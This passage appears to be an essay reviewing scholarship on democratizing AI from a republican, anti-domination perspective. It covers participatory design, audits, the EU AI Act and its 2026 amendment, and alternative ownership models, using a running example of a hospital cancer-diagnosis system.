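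Their own standard comes from the political theorist Mark Warren, who holds that a democratic system has to include the people its decisions affect and give them real influence, turn their separate views into a shared agenda, and be able to carry out what they decide. Democracies do this through seven practices: recognising one another as members, resisting, deliberating, voting, representing, joining groups and leaving them. Each has weaknesses that another can make up for. For instance, a vote can produce a result when deliberation ends without agreement, as it often does, while deliberation can give people reasons to reconsider, which a vote does not.

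Noorman and Swierstra test five proposals against this list. Dan McQuillan's "people's councils" would let citizens question decisions made by machines, but he does not explain what happens when members disagree or how a council would overcome opposition. Koster and colleagues have people vote on solutions that a machine learning system generates, with no discussion beforehand. Maas and Durán's text is not one of the five, so the criticism of it remains general.

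The charge does apply to part of Maas's later work. Maas writes a lot about participation and contestation but little about what to do when affected people disagree. Parents who claim childcare benefits may want fewer fraud checks than other taxpayers do. Both groups may count as affected, and a demand to track their interests does not settle whose interests should prevail. Voting and representation are ways to settle it. Since people cannot leave core AI systems, they have to rely more on the other six practices on Warren's list.

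The list is less useful for deciding how much democracy is enough. Noorman and Swierstra acknowledge that critics question Warren's choice of functions and practices, and they consider trade-offs among these unavoidable. Their most useful addition is that people may need to change a system after it is designed. Members of an energy community might agree that cars should charge in order of arrival, then later decide that doctors should go first. Consulting them once, during the design, would not help if nobody could change the software afterwards. This fits the republican view that people need lasting control over power, not just a say at the start.

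### Democratization as a matter of relationships

Wielinga and Buijsman, who also work at Delft, complain that advocates explain how to democratize AI in much more detail than why. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that developers must listen to the people their systems affect in order to treat them as equals. Some advocates argue that consulting people produces better systems, but if that were the only reason, developers would have no reason to consult people whenever experts could do equally well alone.

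Part of Wielinga and Buijsman's evidence is psychological. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that people value "voice", a chance to be heard, and "benevolence", the willingness of those in charge to consider their needs. They admit that the participants may instead have learned, by trying alternatives, that the original division was best.

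The experiment also measured whether people thought a procedure was fair, not whether it was fair. A republican has a particular reason to be wary of this argument, because a kind master could give a slave both a hearing and goodwill.

Their other argument does more to answer this worry. It uses Iris Marion Young's account, on which people are dominated if others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. Young calls thorough social and political democracy the opposite of domination. This argument reaches democracy in fewer steps than Maas's, but only because democracy is almost part of the definition. Anyone who thinks a good regulator could protect people's freedom will not accept the definition either.

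The argument works best for public bodies. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2021 study of Dutch municipalities in which civil servants often introduced algorithms at their own discretion, without a policy decision by politicians. Residents therefore had no part in the choice, even indirectly. Wielinga and Buijsman say that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate the citizens whom that government represented, though it could still oppress groups whose views had been ignored. Himmelreich could agree that this is a problem, since he wants more democratic administration.

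Wielinga and Buijsman dispute his claim that democratization duplicates existing institutions, arguing that laws leave many important choices open. A law that required watermarks on AI-generated work would not mean that the public had agreed to let companies replace their translators with AI. But a legislature may leave a choice open on purpose, and companies can also replace translators with cheaper ones abroad without asking the public. Wielinga and Buijsman need some account of how much a decision must affect people before they are entitled to a say in it, which they treat as a somewhat open question.

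Wielinga and Buijsman take the burdens of participation more seriously than Maas and Moreno Inglés do. People from oppressed groups may end up doing unpaid work for a committee that mainly helps a company launch its product smoothly. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and involving them mainly in governance, because it gives them control and takes less of their labour than design does. They also want oppressed groups to have guaranteed representation, because a majority can ignore them in a vote.

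Democratic control could also make a system worse at its job. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a fair procedure can sometimes matter more than the best outcome, but they give no rule for when. Many patients would give up their say over a diagnostic system for a more accurate diagnosis. A republican can allow this if the patients or their representatives choose to leave the matter to experts and can change their minds later.

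## Contestability, independent checks and ownership

Maas's remedies have become more ambitious since 2022, expanding from single systems, such as one bank's lending software, to how whole economies treat innovation.

In the 2022 paper on machine learning, Maas considered two ways to end domination: making everyone equally powerful or making the powerful answerable. Maas rejected the first as unrealistic, because everyone would have to be a developer, a deployer and a subject of the same system, and most people have neither the technical knowledge nor the wish to build AI. To make the powerful answerable, Maas proposed external audits and design methods that involve affected people early.

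### Audits and early objections

Suppose a hospital wants a system that uses scans and medical records to predict which patients have cancer. Someone has to decide how many tumours the system may miss in order to spare healthy people unnecessary biopsies. If the hospital and its supplier decide this alone, patients depend on a choice they cannot influence.

An external auditor could test whether the system misses more tumours in some groups than in others. Maas wants outsiders to do this because shapers who rely on internal checks are supervising themselves, and cites research suggesting that external audits make results less discriminatory. But an auditor whom the hospital chooses and can replace gives patients little control. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that regulators approve auditors and make them disclose their financial relationships.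 It also recommends outside scrutiny whenever providers set the benchmark or pick the evidence.

The same article has answers to two common objections. Where a full report would expose trade secrets, the auditor could put them in a confidential annex and publish a summary. Standard templates could keep costs down, and regulators could concentrate on systems that shape people's access to services such as healthcare, credit and welfare, which are roughly Maas's core systems. A drawback of the annex is that patients would have to trust whoever reads it.

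The design methods include participatory design and value-sensitive design. Participatory design began in Scandinavia to emancipate workers who had to use new technology. In value-sensitive design, designers try to build in the values of the people a technology affects. Maas likes these methods because people can object while the design can still change. This matters more for opaque systems, whose results are hard to contest afterwards. At the hospital, patients could challenge the number of missed tumours before anyone trained the model. But Maas noted in 2022 that value-sensitive design is vague about whom designers should include.

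### Participation at the developer's discretion

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) mainly object to this vagueness. Suppose the hospital invites ten patients to join a panel. If it can drop any of them at any time and choose which suggestions to adopt, it has as much power as before. Patients it did not invite have no way to join. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare developers in this position to a benevolent dictator, because in both cases people have a say only as long as someone else wants them to. They admit that some readers will find the comparison extreme.

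A panel can even make matters worse by making the hospital's decision seem more legitimate than it is, which critics call "participation-washing". *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, a study in TU Delft's repository, describes participation in AI as mostly short-term and consultative, and sometimes a way to hide labour.

Competition also discourages voluntary efforts. Maas and Moreno Inglés cite an argument by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni that each company does best by ignoring ethical guidelines, even though all would be better off if they all cooperated. A supplier that spends months consulting patients may lose the hospital's contract to one that does not. Legally requiring every supplier to consult patients would remove this disadvantage.

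Still, voluntary participation does shift some power. Patients on a panel learn things that outsiders do not, and they can embarrass a hospital that ignores them. If domination comes in degrees, as Maas holds, their participation reduces it somewhat.

### How much say counts as power

In a 1969 article for city planners, Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation as rungs on a ladder. On the bottom rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting decisions. The middle rungs are tokenism, where officials consult people but give their answers little weight. The top rungs are "citizen power", where people share the final decisions with the authorities, receive delegated power, or control the whole process.

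Maas and Moreno Inglés think only the top rungs empower anyone. They add that affected people would have real control only if they could, for instance, refuse a system altogether. Designers usually ask participants how to build a system and seldom ask whether to build it.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a more detailed scale, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It shows how much of a decision an authority has handed over to a democratic process, such as an assembly of people chosen by lot. Applied to the hospital's choice about missed tumours, the levels would look like this:

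| Level | What the democratic process does | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Managers set the limit alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | A patient assembly makes recommendations, which managers interpret as they like |
| 2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The assembly sets the limit, but managers can amend or veto it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Managers cannot veto the limit if it is feasible |
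| 4 | Starts automatically | The assembly meets whenever the hospital plans to replace the model |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when and how assemblies meet |

At level 3, the assembly's decisions bind the hospital, but the hospital still decides whether to call an assembly and what to ask it. It could let patients choose the wording of the result letters while keeping decisions about the error rate for itself. A republican would therefore want at least level 4. Even then, the hospital might be able to withdraw its promise, so Ovadya and colleagues also consider whether an authority can bind itself legally or technically.

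They hope that companies will adopt such processes voluntarily, and argue that this would cost companies less than reacting to regulation or losing the public's trust. But a company that adopts them for this reason can drop them when the costs change. One of their examples is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one clause in training a model it released. The public's role was advisory, since Anthropic decided how to use the results.

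Ovadya and colleagues also warn against handing over power too quickly. If an assembly's members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process makes their mistakes hard to reverse. Patients could die if an assembly misunderstood the error rates. Maas and Moreno Inglés pay much less attention to this risk.

### Giving participation legal force

Maas says participation needs "teeth", meaning laws that citizens can use to force developers to take their input into account. Maas and Moreno Inglés would require every design process to include an independent person or body trained in stakeholder inclusion, who would suggest whom to invite and check that the developers considered what those people said. They do not want the law itself to list whom to invite, because even hospitals in the same country diagnose and treat patients differently. Developers would have to disclose the input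 and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

At the hospital, the independent party might invite cancer patients, people who had needless biopsies, and radiologists. If they asked for fewer missed tumours and the supplier refused because of the cost, the supplier would have to give that reason.

Under the proposal, the independent party decides who counts as affected. Maas concedes that being affected is a matter of degree. If Cambridge Analytica did sway the 2016 election, it had the most effect on the voters it persuaded, less on people who never used Facebook but lived under the winner, and less still on a farmer in New Zealand. These differences help rank people's claims to be included but don't show where to set the cutoff. Whoever sets it has power over the people left out. Choosing participants by lot, as Ovadya and colleagues suggest, would limit that power,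 although someone would still have to define the population to draw from.

Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest that the same party could both help developers include people and check whether they did so properly, but that party would then be judging its own work. They do not explain who would hear a challenge or what would follow if it succeeded. If the supplier only had to write a longer explanation, patients would still be on the middle rungs of the ladder. None of these measures lets people refuse a system, though Maas and Moreno Inglés treat refusal as part of real control.

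The right to contest also belongs to the people who took part in the design. If the system misses a patient's tumour five years later, that patient needs a different right, such as the right to a review by a doctor who does not rely on the software. Maas mentions "contestability by design", meaning building ways to object into a system, as a subject for further research.

All this is harder for systems with a wider reach. Maas and Moreno Inglés expect a medical system to need less participation than one for public administration, and a system with global reach, such as ChatGPT, to need the most. Even the hospital may face the difficulties of a larger system, because its supplier might build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many services share. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that an error in such a model is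 likely to recur across its uses. Drawing on their work, Sharvari Bondre argues that communities can hardly shape a model meant to work everywhere, that adapting it for local use can leave its biases in place, and that its developers have little incentive to share control. A patient assembly could still keep the model out of its hospital, but it would have little influence over the model itself.

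### The EU AI Act

Maas considers the European Union's AI Act the most serious attempt at regulation so far, because without it developers and deployers would make all the important choices themselves. Maas mainly objects that the Act leaves participation optional. Under the Act, providers should, "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders" in managing risks, and deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess a system's impact.

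Both phrases are in the final Act, in recitals 65 and 96. Recitals explain a law and help courts to interpret it, but they create no duties, so the hospital could leave patients out. The Act does let anyone who suspects a breach complain to the supervising authority, and affected people can demand an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, including those about credit and benefits. The right to an explanation does not cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

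Maas's older complaint about internal checks holds for some systems but not others. The Act lets the provider of credit-scoring software assess its own compliance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* explains that for some other uses, an outside organisation called a notified body has to audit the documentation. The hospital's system would get an outside check if it counted as a high-risk medical device, because the Act puts devices in that category only when medical device law already requires an outside check. That check would cover safety and compliance, not whether patients had a say.

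Maas also objects to the influence of industry. OpenAI lobbied successfully to keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category, though the final EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Industry may have a more lasting influence through technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Private bodies write these standards, often with experts from the companies that will have to follow them. Maas doubts that these experts are qualified to turn human rights into technical requirements, since they need a degree or industrial experience but no training in law or policy.

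The standards have also affected when the law applies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Private bodies therefore helped determine when the law would start protecting people, even if nobody delayed on purpose.

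The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, puts most medical devices that use AI in the later group, which would probably include the hospital's system.

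The duties for such devices may also become lighter. A new paragraph in the AI Act, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on some of these duties where product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The Commission had separately proposed easing the Act's burden on makers of medical devices, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

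Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly made cosmetic changes and gained time. This is compatible with Maas's criticism, because a law can require a lot of paperwork from companies and still give patients no say. But Maas's remedies would add more work, and Maas does not weigh the deaths that would result if they delayed a system that finds tumours earlier.

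### Three accounts of digital domination

Maas considers better regulation of AI insufficient, because the next technology would start out as uncontrolled as AI did. In the dissertation's last chapter, Maas compares three accounts of what causes digital domination, each with a different remedy.

On the interactional account, AI systems dominate people because the systems' makers can interfere arbitrarily with people's basic liberties, and the remedy is transparency, public involvement and regulation. Maas thinks this account is mostly right but leaves open when domination starts and whom it includes. The difficulty comes from Dorothea Gädeke's 2020 paper on whether a mugger dominates. If being able to interfere is enough for domination, a mugger might dominate everyone in a park as soon as he walks in.

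Gädeke replies that a mugger dominates his victim only when the victim has no recourse. In a patriarchal society where the police ignore women, he dominates a woman he robs, but not a man whom the police would take seriously. Closing the park at midnight would prevent muggings but would not change how the police treat women.

Maas, who has no children but might have some one day, applies the same test to the Dutch childcare benefits system. It seems too broad to say that the system already dominates Maas. But if domination starts only when the system handles a claim, then domination is no longer distinct from actual interference.

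The marginalized account avoids this problem by limiting domination to groups that society already oppresses. An official or company can dominate an immigrant parent directly when the system handles a claim, which Gädeke calls interpersonal domination. The parent's inferior position continues between claims, which Gädeke calls systemic domination. On this account, the system would never dominate Maas, a native of the Netherlands, and the remedy would be to end the underlying injustice. Maas rejects this as an account of digital domination because it treats technology as only making old oppression worse, and because it leaves out people such as the teachers and scriptwriters whose work ChatGPT disrupted.

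Maas favours the socio-economic account, which traces the problem to a freedom to innovate beyond public control. Andrew Torrance and Eric von Hippel observe that people who oppose an innovation generally have to prove that it is illegal or unreasonably harmful, which is hard with a new technology. When Facebook started, nobody could have shown that it might contribute to genocide in Myanmar, as critics later said it had. Regulation usually follows innovation, a pattern Waheed Hussain calls "anarchic innovation". OpenAI, for instance, released ChatGPT while the AI Act was still a draft.

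On this account, innovators who might succeed dominate everyone in a digital society. The domination is interpersonal when people are subject to an unregulated innovation, and systemic at other times, because another unregulated innovation may appear. Maas began the doctorate thinking the problem was the technical limits of AI, but changed their mind, partly because of ChatGPT and partly because Ukraine's army came to depend on Elon Musk's satellites.

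This account still has the problem it was meant to solve. If it is too broad to say that a benefits system dominates someone who may have children later, it is surely too broad to say that unknown inventors dominate everyone who may encounter their products. Calling the domination systemic does not help much, because for Gädeke systemic domination rests on a group's inferior standing, as with women in a patriarchy, while innovators are a changing group that most people could in principle join.

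Maas's claims about regulation are also hard to reconcile in the hospital case. Maas writes that it would be incorrect to speak of domination in healthcare or the car industry, because innovation there is much more regulated. Yet healthcare is one of Maas's core sectors, and Maas argues in the same chapter that control by a third party is not enough. If regulators approved the hospital's system without giving patients any say, the first claim would imply that nobody dominates the patients, while the second would imply that someone does. The interactional account gives a clearer answer, and Maas allows that readers can keep it if they reject the socio-economic one.

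The point about the burden of proof is useful whether or not every inventor dominates everyone else. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before doctors may prescribe it. Governments could ask the same of developers who make software for courts and benefits offices.

### Who owns the system

Rules about participation do not change who owns a company. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) describes how Musk, after buying Twitter, asked its users whether he should step down as its head and promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, and 57.5% said yes. Musk stepped down as chief executive some months later, but he still owned the company.

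Maas and Moreno Inglés use Marx's idea of the means of production to explain why ownership matters. For AI, these means include data, undersea cables and above all computing power, which few organisations can afford. They note that deals by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. Even if patients had a legal right to help design an AI system for cancer, they would still have no influence over which diseases a supplier found profitable enough to work on.

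They discuss three alternatives. One is the platform cooperative, Trebor Scholz's term for an online business owned and run by its workers, either alone or with other groups. The choice of members is crucial, because if only the supplier's programmers owned the company that made the hospital's system, they would no longer have a boss, but patients would depend on them just as before.

James Muldoon's "platform socialism" is broader. Cooperatives, data trusts, mutual societies and international networks would own digital assets, with each asset owned at the smallest workable scale, whether local, regional, national or global. A region's hospitals and patients might jointly own a diagnostic system, while a global body managed the underlying model. Of the three proposals, only this one directly addresses systems with worldwide reach, but Maas and Moreno Inglés admit it still lacks a clear roadmap.

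The third alternative is the decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members use a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to vote and keep records. Supporters hope this will make cooperatives more transparent and their members more active. But using a blockchain does not determine who gets a vote. Many of these organisations give more votes to members who hold more tokens, which would again give wealthier people more power.

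Public ownership has its own dangers. State ownership of the Dutch childcare benefits system did not protect the parents the system flagged. Maas warns that a government with sole power to decide which AI systems to build could itself dominate citizens. Companies can also capture the bodies meant to control them, for example when regulators and industry exchange staff.

Maas suggests two directions for research. One is an "enlightened" capitalism, in which businesses put the public interest before profit. Unless someone can make them do so, the public would still depend on their goodwill. The other is associative democracy, which leaves many decisions to citizens so that the state does not hold all the power. A patients' association might then have a formal role in deciding whether the hospital could use its system. The association would also need safeguards, since taking money from the supplier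 would make it no more independent than a regulator hoping for a job there.
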